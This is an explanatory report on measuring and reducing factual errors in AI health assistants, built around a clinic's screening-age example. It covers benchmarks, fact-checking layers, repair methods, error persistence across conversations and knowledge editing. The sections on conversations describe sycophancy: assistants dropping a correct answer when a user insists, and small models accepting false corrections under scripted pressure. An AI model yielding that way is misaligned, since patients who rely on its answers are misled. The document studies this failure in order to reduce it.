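OpenAI has tested its models on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors in these conversations than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged error significantly less often. *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update of Sol with factual error rates about 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's previous everyday model. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra made substantially fewer errors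 than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these tests use unusually difficult conversations, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

OpenAI's choice of conversations makes new models look somewhat better than they are, because each conversation was included after an older model failed on it. A new model that made just as many errors overall, but different ones, would appear to have improved. This can't explain the whole improvement, though. The August update had a similar gain on two other sets of prompts that OpenAI did not choose for earlier failures, one of them made up of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A more serious limitation for the clinic is that users can flag only the errors they notice, so a patient who hears "50" and believes it will not flag anything.

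### Knowing when to decline

A low hallucination rate may show only that a model readily declines to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, at 1%. To score that low, it must have declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A model that small can't answer many correctly, so it probably declined most of the test.

A model can lower its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, by declining questions at random. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's rate is 99% because it almost never declines. If it declined half of the questions at random, the rate would fall to about 43%, although the model would be no better at recognizing its own errors. It would then get only 12% of the questions right and about 37% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions but got 22% right and 26% wrong. When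 it answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini, so it was declining mostly where it would have been wrong.

So the objection is fair when the hallucination rate is considered alone, but much weaker when the rate falls and accuracy doesn't. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. If accuracy rose from 58% to 62%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from about 39 per 100 questions to about 19.

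Shorter answers can also leave out useful information, which an error count doesn't measure. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in the flagged conversations. But on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, its answers were about 45% shorter and it scored 53.2, compared with 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, even after an adjustment for length. OpenAI attributes the lower score to the shorter answers covering fewer of the details that are graded. Astra's answers were about as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's and it scored slightly higher, at 58.3, so a model can make fewer errors without becoming less helpful.

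Kalai and colleagues' rule gives abstention a score of 0, as if declining did no harm. For the 47-year-old patient, it might. "I don't know, please ask your doctor" is better than "50", because it leaves the question open. But a patient who has no regular doctor, or who came to the assistant to avoid making an appointment, may do nothing, and the screening is delayed just the same. If declining costs $a$ points and a wrong answer costs $k$, the model should answer when

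$$p > \frac{k - a}{k + 1}$$

If a wrong answer loses 3 points and declining loses half a point, the confidence needed to answer drops from 75% to 62.5%, so the model that was 70% sure should now answer.

The clinic can reduce the downside of declining by making refusals more useful. The assistant could say that it can't confirm the current starting age, link to the Task Force's page, and offer to pass the question to a nurse. Where the clinic can't provide this follow-up, it should be more reluctant to let the assistant refuse.

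## Building a fact-checking layer around the model

A checker only produces a score, so the fact-checking layer also needs rules for which replies to check, what text to compare them with, the score below which a reply fails, and what to do with failed replies. It can send a failed reply with a warning, repair it, withhold it, or refer it to a person. For example, a clinic might let greetings through unchecked, compare all other replies with its current leaflets, and refer any that score below 0.7 to a nurse.

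### NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source library that developers place between a model and its users. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes the library's basic fact check, which prompts a language model to judge whether the retrieved passages entail the reply. The assistant refuses to respond if the score is below 0.5, but changing this threshold has no effect because the model answers only yes or no. A developer who wants a stricter or looser check has to reword the prompt or switch to a checker with graded scores, such as AlignScore, which the library also supports.

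The check runs only when the developer's code calls it, for instance whenever a user asks about a particular report. This avoids delaying small talk, but the developer has to predict which questions need checking. The clinic might switch it on for questions about screening and still miss "Am I too young to worry about this?"

The standard prompt also leaves out the patient's question, so a reply such as "Yes, you can wait" gives the checker little information. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), a tutorial for customer-support assistants, gives its checker the whole conversation. That checker scores each sentence for accuracy, relevance and compliance with company policy.

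Sometimes the checking model reaches its output limit before it gives a verdict, typically because it reasons at length first. NeMo then scores the reply 0 and blocks it. This is a safe default for a clinic, but if the limit is too low, it will block accurate replies.

When there are no passages to check against, the library can ask the model for two more answers and test whether they agree with the first. The developer can set it to block a doubtful reply or to add the message "The previous answer is prone to hallucination and may not be accurate." This warning gives a patient a reason to distrust the answer but doesn't help them find the right one. If the model gives the same answer every time, such as "50", no warning appears, even if the answer is wrong.

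### Amazon Bedrock's grounding check

Amazon Bedrock is a service for running AI models on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that gives each reply a grounding score, for how well the source supports it, and a relevance score, for whether it answers the question. If a patient asks at what age to start having colonoscopies, the relevance score could catch a reply that accurately describes how to prepare for one but never gives an age. The developer sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99, and chooses whether Bedrock blocks failed replies or only reports them, which lets a clinic see what the check would have blocked before relying on it.

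Gupta (2024), an Amazon employee, demonstrates the check in *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*, with an Amazon shareholder letter as the source and a minimum grounding score of 0.85. When Gupta asks what Amazon is doing in quantum computing, the model describes the company's Braket service. The letter doesn't mention quantum computing, so the reply scores 0.01 and Bedrock blocks it. Braket is real, so the reply may well have been true, although Gupta presents the block as preventing a hallucination. Blocking the reply makes sense only if the operator wants answers from the letter alone.

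The check comes in two versions, Classic and Standard. Classic, the default, lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. AWS says Classic does not support conversational uses, so a clinic that keeps the default is using a check that isn't meant for its assistant. Standard supports conversational uses, and AWS suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7. If the clinic switches to Standard and later updates its settings without naming the version, Bedrock returns the check to Classic, which can score the same reply differently.

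### Turning a policy into logic

Bedrock also offers "automated reasoning checks", which test replies against formal rules instead of a passage. Language models first extract variables and if-then rules from a policy document, and the operator then reviews and tests them. The clinic's leaflet might yield this rule:

$$\text{average risk} \land (45 \le \text{age} \le 75) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{screening recommended}$$

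Suppose the 47-year-old asks whether it is time for a test, and the assistant replies, "No, you don't need one yet." The check, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes it, has two steps:

1. Several language models independently translate the exchange into the policy's variables. Here the age is 47, and the claim is that screening is not recommended. The share of models that agree is the confidence score.
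2. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compares the translation with the rules.

If the patient has already said that they are at average risk, the claim contradicts the rule and the result is "invalid". If they haven't, the result is "satisfiable", because the claim could be true or false depending on a missing fact. The check returns one example where the claim is true and one where it is false, and AWS suggests asking the user about the missing condition, which for the clinic is family history. This is an advantage over a support score, which doesn't show what the assistant should have asked.

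The solver's step is mathematically sound, but the translation can be wrong. The result also covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass if no variable records whether the note is fake. The checks work only in English, and they report results without blocking anything, so the clinic's own software must act on them.

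AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives the accuracy figure in its title but doesn't describe a test. Another AWS announcement from the same month, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), gives the figure as up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". That could mean that the check accepts 99% of correct replies, but a clinic also needs to know how many wrong ones it catches.

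### When errors are rare

Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 replies and 50 of them are wrong. The checker catches 80% of the wrong replies and wrongly flags 10% of the right ones. It flags 40 wrong replies and 95 right ones, 135 in all. If the clinic withholds these, it delivers 865 replies, of which 10 are wrong. The error rate among delivered replies falls from 5% to 1.2%, but only about 30% of the flagged replies were wrong.

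In general, if a fraction $p$ of replies are wrong, and the checker flags a fraction $r$ of the wrong ones and $f$ of the right ones, then

$$\text{share of flagged replies that are wrong} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

As the assistant improves, the share of flags that are correct falls. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies were wrong, the same checker would flag 8 wrong replies and 99 right ones, so about 7% of its flags would be correct. A nurse reviewing the flagged replies would find about one error in every 13, and might stop reading carefully.

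What the clinic does with the 135 flagged replies matters as much as how it finds them. Withholding them deprives 95 patients of a correct answer. If the clinic sends them with warnings instead, all 50 errors reach patients, and about 70% of the warnings are on correct answers. A nurse who takes two minutes per reply would need four and a half hours to review the flagged replies. If the nurse judges every one correctly, all 1,000 patients get an answer and only 10 of the answers are wrong.

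The clinic can also change the threshold. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested several thresholds on 6,921 claims that they could match to human labels. The table applies their rates to 1,000 single-claim replies, again with 50 wrong.

| Minimum support score | Wrong replies caught | Right replies flagged | Wrong replies among those delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39 | 183 | 11 of 778 (1.4%) |
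| 0.5 | 43 | 257 | 7 of 700 (1.0%) |
| 0.9 | 46 | 369 | 4 of 585 (0.7%) |

Raising the minimum from 0.1 to 0.9 catches 7 more errors but also withholds 186 more correct answers. That might be worthwhile for drug doses, but probably not for opening hours. The claims came from answers that another detector had already flagged, so the rates could be quite different for a clinic's own replies.

### Early methods of repair

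Repair is meant to remove an error while keeping the rest of the reply. *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) repairs dialogue with a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl". A small model, the critic, marks names that look wrong. The system blanks them out, uses the surrounding conversation to form a query, and fills each gap with the best-fitting name from the graph. In one conversation, a model said that Roald Dahl wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, and the system replaced these with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

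The researchers trained the critic on correct replies that they had corrupted by swapping in other names or reversing who did what to whom. On 500 replies labelled by people, it had a precision of 83% and a recall of 61%. In human ratings of 200 flagged replies from one system, repair reduced the share with hallucinations from 97.5% to 56.5%, but also lowered the fluency score from 92.5 to 88.5. Replacing every name without using the critic gave worse results than no repair.

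*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses web search instead of a fixed graph, so it can edit more than names. A language model writes questions that cover each part of the reply, and Google Search finds pages for each question. The model compares the reply with the best snippet and edits the reply only if the two disagree. Software rejects very large edits.

Gao and colleagues measured how much of the edited reply the evidence supported. They also measured how much of the original survived, because an editor could get perfect support by replacing the reply with a web page. On conversational answers, their editor raised the share of supported sentences from 13.2% to 28.3%, and 95.6% of the edited replies kept their original intent. Another editor reached 48.7% support but kept the original intent in only 39.7% of replies.

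RARR's mistakes would matter in a clinic. It can correct a fact but keep a conclusion that depends on the error. For example, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but still said he can count to five on one hand. The same flaw could turn "Screening starts at 50, so you have three years" into "Screening starts at 45, so you have three years." RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence.

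Chain-of-Verification has the model check its own work without any documents. In one variant, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test its facts, and answers each question separately without seeing the draft. It then compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) found that this variant worked best for biographies.

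Hiding the draft helps because a model that sees its earlier mistake tends to repeat it. On questions asking for lists of people, such as politicians born in Boston, precision was 0.17 without checking, 0.29 when the model could see its draft while checking, and 0.36 when it couldn't. Open checking questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" also work better than yes-or-no questions such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?", because models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests.

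The lists became more precise but also lost some correct answers. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, while the number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Biographies lost a much smaller share of their correct facts. Their FActScore, the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3, so the number of supported facts fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8.

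Chain-of-Verification helps when a model can state a fact correctly if asked about it separately but gets it wrong in a long answer. It can't help if the model has learned the wrong fact. The clinic's model would answer "50" again if asked separately at what age screening starts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers without outside data.

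### How much repair removes

The simplest way to repair a reply is to delete whatever the source doesn't support. *Trustful LLMs* (Zhu and Mandivarapu, 2024) describes a Microsoft system for product questions that breaks a reply into subject-relation-object facts, replaces those that conflict with the retrieved text, and removes phrases it can't trace to that text. GPT-4 gave the corrected replies from a small model the maximum groundedness rating of 5, compared with 3.72 for the same model with ordinary retrieval. The method also removed 18% of the entities in the replies. The perfect rating is unsurprising because the system removes unsupported text, and it doesn't show whether the replies remained useful.

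In August 2026, Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of repairing the same 916 RAGTruth answers, which a detector had flagged. They split the answers into 7,926 claims and marked for repair the 3,014 that had a support score below 0.5. The first method deleted these claims. The second tried to replace each claim with text from the source, and deleted it if that failed. The third had a model rewrite each claim, and fell back on the second method if the rewrite failed. Software rejected any replacement that contained a number, date or name missing from the source, and checked the edited text again. Only 913 of the 1,686 proposed rewrites passed.

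Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained unsupported content.

| Repair | Claims kept | Text kept | Fall in faulty answers (Qwen judge) | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62% | 64% | 39 points | 26 points | 4 points |
| Replace with source text | 72% | 75% | 32 points | 22 points | 3 points |
| Rewrite | 79% | 80% | 28 points | 21 points | 2 points |

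All three judges rank the methods in the same order, but their estimates of the size of the effect vary widely. The Qwen judge flagged more than half of the answers even after deletion. The judges seem far too strict. Before any repair, they flagged between 74% and 98% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. The order is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages.

The system seems to have removed a lot of correct content. Only about 40% of the claims the checker flagged overlapped an error that annotators had marked, so deletion would remove about three apparently sound claims for every two faulty ones. The system edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers. Deletion kept 75% of their text on average, compared with 90% for rewriting.

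A repair can keep more of an answer's text without preserving its meaning. In one answer, the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence about its confusing menu, and the study counts that text as kept. Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were complete or useful. The detector had also missed 203 of the 943 faulty answers in the test set, so more than a fifth never reached the repair stage.

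For the clinic, deletion would work well on "Screening starts at 45, and a colonoscopy is needed every five years", because the first half is correct and useful by itself. Deletion would be dangerous if it removed "if you're at average risk" from an otherwise correct answer. With replies this short, it may be safer to have the model write a new answer from the leaflet, and check that, than to edit the old one.

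### Delay and streaming

More accurate checks generally take longer. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) proposes a first test that scores each token against a fixed table in about 2.6 microseconds and sends only uncertain or high-risk replies to slower checkers. The test's ranking score is about 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. Methods that compare several answers typically score about 0.75 but take seconds. A first test so close to guessing would let many errors through, so a clinic would do better to select replies by subject and always run the slower check on those that mention ages, intervals or doses.

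Delay is a bigger problem when the assistant streams its reply, displaying words as the model produces them. The patient may have read "50" before a check of the whole reply finishes. Checking every token is fast enough, but *SentGuard* (2026) reports that judging such fragments gives unstable decisions. SentGuard instead buffers the text and checks it a sentence at a time while the model continues writing. It was built to catch harmful content and tested only on that.

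Checking facts one sentence at a time can miss errors that depend on later sentences. The true sentence about adults aged 50 to 75 misleads the 47-year-old only if no later sentence covers ages 45 to 49. Commercial products have similar limits. AWS warns that with streaming, Bedrock may show a user an entire irrelevant reply before marking it as irrelevant, and Bedrock's automated reasoning checks don't support streaming.

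*Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) scores pieces of text for the risk of hallucination as the model produces them, and discards and regenerates the risky ones before later text can build on them. However, the check relies on the model's internal signals, so an outdated figure to which the model assigns high confidence would probably pass. The clinic's replies are only a few sentences long, so the clinic can wait for the check to finish before showing anything.

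### Errors that the checker shares

A second checker can catch errors the first one misses. If each misses 20% of wrong replies and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%, so 2 of the 50 errors get through instead of 10. If both have the same outdated figure in their weights, they miss the same replies, so the second catches nothing new but still adds false alarms. If two independent checkers each flag 10% of correct replies, the layer flags 19% of them, or about 180 instead of 95.

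In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) accept that every model can hallucinate, but argue that a layered system can keep hallucinations from reaching the user unnoticed. They work for FlowX.AI, which sells AI systems to businesses. Their system combines answers from approved documents, fixed workflows, several kinds of checking, abstention, full records, and monitoring over time. They describe the share of errors that escape as the result of multiplying the shares that each layer misses, which is true only if the layers fail independently.

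The paper's own experiment on RAGTruth gives little support to the claim in its title. The experiment tested two of the checks on 2,700 answers. One searches the source for the names and numbers in an answer, and the other asks a language model to judge the answer. Each figure below is the probability that a check ranks a random faulty answer as riskier than a random sound one.

| Check | Ranking score |
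|---|---|
| Text matching | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.843 |
| Text matching averaged with Claude | 0.841 |
| Text matching averaged with GPT | 0.837 |

Averaging in the second check slightly lowered this score but slightly raised another measure, average precision. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge that a plain average is a poor way to combine a strong signal with a weak one. They suggest learned weights or separate thresholds but did not test either.

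The paper also tested abstention, using text matching alone. Withholding the half of the answers with the weakest support raised the share of sound answers from 65.1% to 76.0%. The system would withhold 1,350 answers, about 730 of them sound, and deliver another 1,350, about 324 of them faulty. The judges rank answers better than text matching does, so abstaining based on their scores should work better, but the paper doesn't report that result.

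The paper describes text matching as a strong detector of errors in answers based on structured data, such as the business records in RAGTruth, where it has an F1 of 0.776. But the published precision and recall figures imply that about 64% of those answers contain an error, so flagging every answer would give about the same F1, 0.78. RAGTruth's older models also make far more errors than a current assistant would. The experiment did not cover the full system, and the only complete demonstration uses an invented insurance company with invented figures. The paper also acknowledges that some errors will always escape detection.

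### When the layer trusts an old leaflet

A checker that has only the leaflet from before 2021 passes the wrong answer, "50", and flags the correct one, "45". If the system also repairs flagged answers, it replaces "45" with "50". An automated reasoning policy built from the old leaflet would prove that "50" follows from the rules and cite the rule as evidence.

Supplying both leaflets may not help. AWS says that Bedrock evaluates multiple sources together, so either age could count as supported. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem with web pages. RARR retrieved an article supporting the claim that California produces the most peaches when it searched for that claim, but a newer article naming South Carolina when it searched for "Which state produces the most peaches?" A neutral question is less likely to retrieve a page that repeats the original mistake, but the page may still be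 out of date.

The clinic can give each leaflet an owner and an expiry date, and set the layer to exclude expired ones. It can also keep a list of test questions with known answers and run them after every change. AWS offers saved tests like these for its reasoning policies. The expected answers should come from the Task Force's current page, because a test copied from the old leaflet will pass as long as the assistant keeps answering "50".

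## How errors spread over a conversation

A fact-checking layer that examines one reply at a time can miss errors carried over from earlier replies. Suppose an assistant that answers from a screening leaflet wrongly tells a 47-year-old patient, "Screening starts at 50", and the checker doesn't catch it. The patient asks, "So I have three years?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, that's right." The second reply is wrong only because it builds on the first, and it contains no age for the checker to compare with the leaflet.

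An assistant may also abandon a correct answer because of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. If it says "45" and the patient insists that it's 50, the assistant may apologize and agree. The false figure is then in the conversation history, just as if the model had produced it unprompted.

### Three turns with citations

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, measured errors over three-turn conversations. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

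For law, research and medicine, a judge built on GPT-5 mini checks up to five claims per reply. It searches the web in up to five rounds, opens web pages and PDFs, and keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. It then decides whether the cited source exists as described and fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. SAFE, an earlier method that checks facts with Google searches, reads only the snippets on the results page, so it can miss a detail deep inside a paper. In one of the benchmark's examples, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

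Programming answers rarely cite anything, so there the judge fails a whole reply if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, while SAFE matched them on 94.0% and 81.8%. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. The judge's lead over SAFE on content is only about seven claims, and the comparison covers one subject out of four. The judge's 12% error rate on content can't explain the large differences below, but it could easily change the order of models with similar scores.

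| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average of the 17 configurations in the study. The average mixes two units, since the programming figure is a share of replies and the others are shares of claims. Without search, the model has to recall a source and its details, and a true statement fails if the source supports only part of it. The 85.6% for medicine therefore doesn't mean that most of the model's medical statements were false.

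Search helped most with references. On research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's false references from 38.6% to 7.0% and its unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, false references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues report that the models often couldn't open the PDFs they found, and that Claude cited more encyclopedias while GPT cited more research papers. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

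Fan and colleagues deliberately exclude stale training data, the clinic's main problem, from the benchmark because they treat it as a separate failure from hallucination. An assistant that wrote "Screening starts at 50" and cited the Task Force's outdated 2016 statement would pass, because the source exists and supports the claim.

### Why later turns are worse

Hallucination rates rose as conversations about law, research and medicine went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. They found some direct evidence in the research questions, where between 3% and 20% of the false references in first answers appeared again later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 false references, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

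Copied references can therefore account for only part of the errors in later turns. A model can also build on a false claim without citing the same source again, which this count would miss. But the follow-up questions may have been harder. In programming, the rate fell over the three turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the task getting narrower, for example from "build X" to "fix this function". A narrower question about a guideline or a court case could raise the rate instead, because it calls for details that appear in few texts.

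Their separate test of obscure facts fits this explanation. They wrote 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers, and others about things they invented, such as a mountain called Everbriar. The models tended to decline questions about invented artworks and papers, but often gave wrong answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title is absent from the training text, while an obscure real one appears just enough to make a guess worthwhile. A patient's follow-up questions may well become similarly obscure, moving from the starting age to the rules for a particular polyp.

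More reasoning before each answer did not reliably prevent errors. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, then rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% throughout. Models that reasoned more also made more claims and cited more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

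### Accepting a false correction

To isolate the effect of the history, researchers need to continue the same conversation in several ways. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, do this with a method called Knowledge Answer Divergence:

1. They ask a model a factual question in two wordings, and continue only if it answers both correctly.
2. A scripted user then pushes a plausible false answer over up to four turns, by contradicting the model, asserting the answer confidently, repeating it and appealing to authority.
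3. When the model first accepts the false answer, they save the conversation.
4. They continue from that saved point in separate copies, changing the history or the next question.

Small models readily accepted false answers. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B did so in 300 of 313 cases. On 78 questions that three sizes of Qwen 3.5 all answered correctly at first, the rate of accepting false answers was 45 percentage points lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

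Models that gave way sometimes returned to the right answer later. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted the false answer in 62 of 67 cases, but gave the right one all 62 times when asked again in the same conversation. Llama recovered in only 24 of its 300 cases. The two would score about the same on a test that recorded only whether a model gave way.

In a more careful comparison, Dutta and colleagues took 46 of Llama's failures, kept the final question the same, and changed what came before it.

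| History before the final question | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 16 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

The model could still produce the right answer in most cases, but the conversation interfered. The gap between 16 and 42 is far too large to be chance, though the exact figures depend on technical details. An earlier run with the full history produced 7 correct answers, even though the final question included an instruction to disregard any prior claims.

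This result shouldn't be generalized to all assistants. The equivalent differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically reliable. Six larger models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion weights, accepted a false answer 87 times. They then answered correctly in 79 of those cases in the same conversation and in 75 in a fresh one. The script also matters, as twelve other ways of applying pressure produced fewer failures on average, by 13 to 29 points depending on the model. When the user disagreed in a more ordinary way, Llama recovered in 32 of 47 cases with the conversation history and 39 of 47 without it.

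Another of their experiments is more worrying for a clinic that relies on a leaflet. After three small models had accepted a false answer in 115 conversations, the user made one more claim, and the researchers graded the next answer automatically. The models mostly followed the user's claim, even when they were given evidence against it. They were correct in 110 cases when the user asserted the truth without evidence, in 7 when the user asserted the falsehood, and in only 33 when the falsehood came with true evidence that contradicted it.

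### Throwing the history away

One remedy is to ask the question again in a fresh conversation whenever the model changes its answer. Dutta and colleagues tried this with two small models. Software asked the question in two wordings, each in its own new conversation, and used the answer only if the two replies matched. Otherwise the system gave no answer.

The policy reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But in a separate test where the user's correction was right, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh conversations didn't include the correction or anything else from the earlier conversation.

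This would work badly for the clinic. Suppose the assistant answers "50", the patient replies that a doctor said 45, and the assistant changes its answer. The software would then query the model in two fresh conversations, get "50" both times because the model's weights are outdated, and restore the error. Putting the current leaflet into each fresh conversation should help, but Dutta and colleagues didn't test that.

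### How long an unsupported claim lasts

An assistant can also introduce a false premise without any pressure, by filling a gap in what the patient has told it. *MEDBENCH V5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracks such claims through simulated clinical conversations, with eight versions of each of 90 cases. One version kept the original information, and the others left out test results, delivered them late, inserted a contradiction, or combined these changes.

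At each turn $t$, a judge model extracts the factual claims $Z_t$ from the reply and compares them with $R_t$, the facts released so far. The unsupported claims are

$$H_t = \{z \in Z_t : R_t \text{ does not support } z\}$$

The benchmark then follows what happens to them. Its main measure is the persistence ratio:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{unsupported claims that reappear in later turns}}{\text{unsupported claims introduced}}$$

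Suppose the clinic's assistant tells the patient "You're at average risk" without asking about family history. The first measure is whether the claim persists, as it does if the assistant repeats it two turns later. The second, cross-contamination, is how often the assistant reasons from such a claim, as in "Since you're at average risk, every ten years is enough." The third is what share of the evidence behind the final conclusion is unsupported. The fourth is whether the assistant withdraws or revises the claim when something contradicts it, such as the patient mentioning a mother with Lynch syndrome.

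The table compares the original text-only cases with versions in which some evidence was missing and some arrived late.

| Model | Unsupported facts, original | Unsupported facts, missing and late | Persistence, original | Persistence, missing and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9% | 11% | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 10% | 11% | 19% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 12% | 12% | 23% |

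The models invented facts only slightly more often, but the invented facts were much more likely to persist. If the altered conversations ran for more turns, that could explain part of the increase, since a claim would have more chances to reappear. Adding an explicit contradiction reduced persistence to between 8% and 13% in these cases, perhaps because it made the models more cautious. But in a set of cases that tested models as agents, the same addition raised persistence for Grok 4.20 from 37% to 47%.

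These percentages are rough because there were only 50 text-only cases and a model did all the labelling. Ding and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human ratings on other open-ended medical tasks and found a correlation of 0.26, but they report no such comparison for persistence.

### Checking the whole conversation

None of these studies built a checker for whole conversations, but their results suggest that one would first have to work out what a short reply refers to. It could then rewrite "Yes, that's right" as "This 47-year-old's first screening test is due in three years" and compare that with the leaflet. Fan and colleagues' judge would skip the original reply because it extracts only claims with a citation.

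The checker needs the history to expand the reply, but it should probably judge the expanded claim without it. Otherwise it may treat the assistant's earlier "50" as evidence, or be swayed by the patient's insistence, as the small models were. For a similar reason, Chain-of-Verification worked better when the draft was left out of the model's context.

Earlier replies also need rechecking, because a claim can lose its support after it has passed a fact-check. Advice to start colorectal cancer screening at 45 is reasonable for a patient who has reported no family history, but wrong once the same patient mentions Lynch syndrome. The clinic's software could keep a list of the assistant's claims, with the evidence for each and any earlier claims it depends on. When a claim loses its support, the software can find every later claim that depends on it.

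It makes more sense to recheck a claim only when the patient adds a relevant fact or the evidence changes than to repeat every check after every message. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims and its errors are independent, a conversation with 20 correct claims has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

When the software finds an earlier error, the assistant should tell the patient. If it silently switches to "45" in later replies, a patient who has already decided to wait three years may not notice. A useful retraction also corrects the conclusion drawn from the error: "I said earlier that screening starts at 50. That was wrong. It starts at 45 for people at average risk, so you may be due now." If the patient has already left the chat, the clinic needs a way to follow up.

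The model also needs a corrected history. The patient's screen can keep both the mistake and the retraction, while the next prompt leaves out the false claim and the replies that depended on it. If the patient might refer back to the mistake, a short note could replace it: "The assistant gave 50 in error; the current leaflet gives 45." Dutta and colleagues' results offer some support for labelling the error. Across 167 saved conversations, models repeated the false answer 70 times when it appeared in the history as fact, but only 13 times when it appeared as an unverified quotation.

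The edit must be narrow enough to keep the patient's age, family history and report of what a doctor said. Otherwise, the software will fail in the same way as the reset policy.

The layer can check a patient's objection against the leaflet, like any other claim, before the assistant changes or keeps its answer. But if the clinic has only the old leaflet, the check will reject the objection of a patient who correctly says 45. That objection may be the only sign that the leaflet is out of date, so the clinic should have a person review disputed answers even when the checker rejects the objection with high confidence.

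## How a fact is edited in a model's weights

Removing a false "50" from a conversation's history protects only the patient in that conversation. The figure is still in the model's weights, so the model may repeat it to the next patient unless someone edits the stored fact.

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. An edit keeps the first two and replaces the third. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write this as

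$$e = (s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$$

The clinic needs the edit (bowel-cancer screening, starting age, 50 → 45). The edit should also change the answer to "How old do I have to be for a first bowel test?" without changing the starting age for breast-cancer screening. Wang and colleagues express these requirements as a constrained optimization problem: the new object (45) must become the preferred answer to every question the edit covers, while all other answers stay the same.

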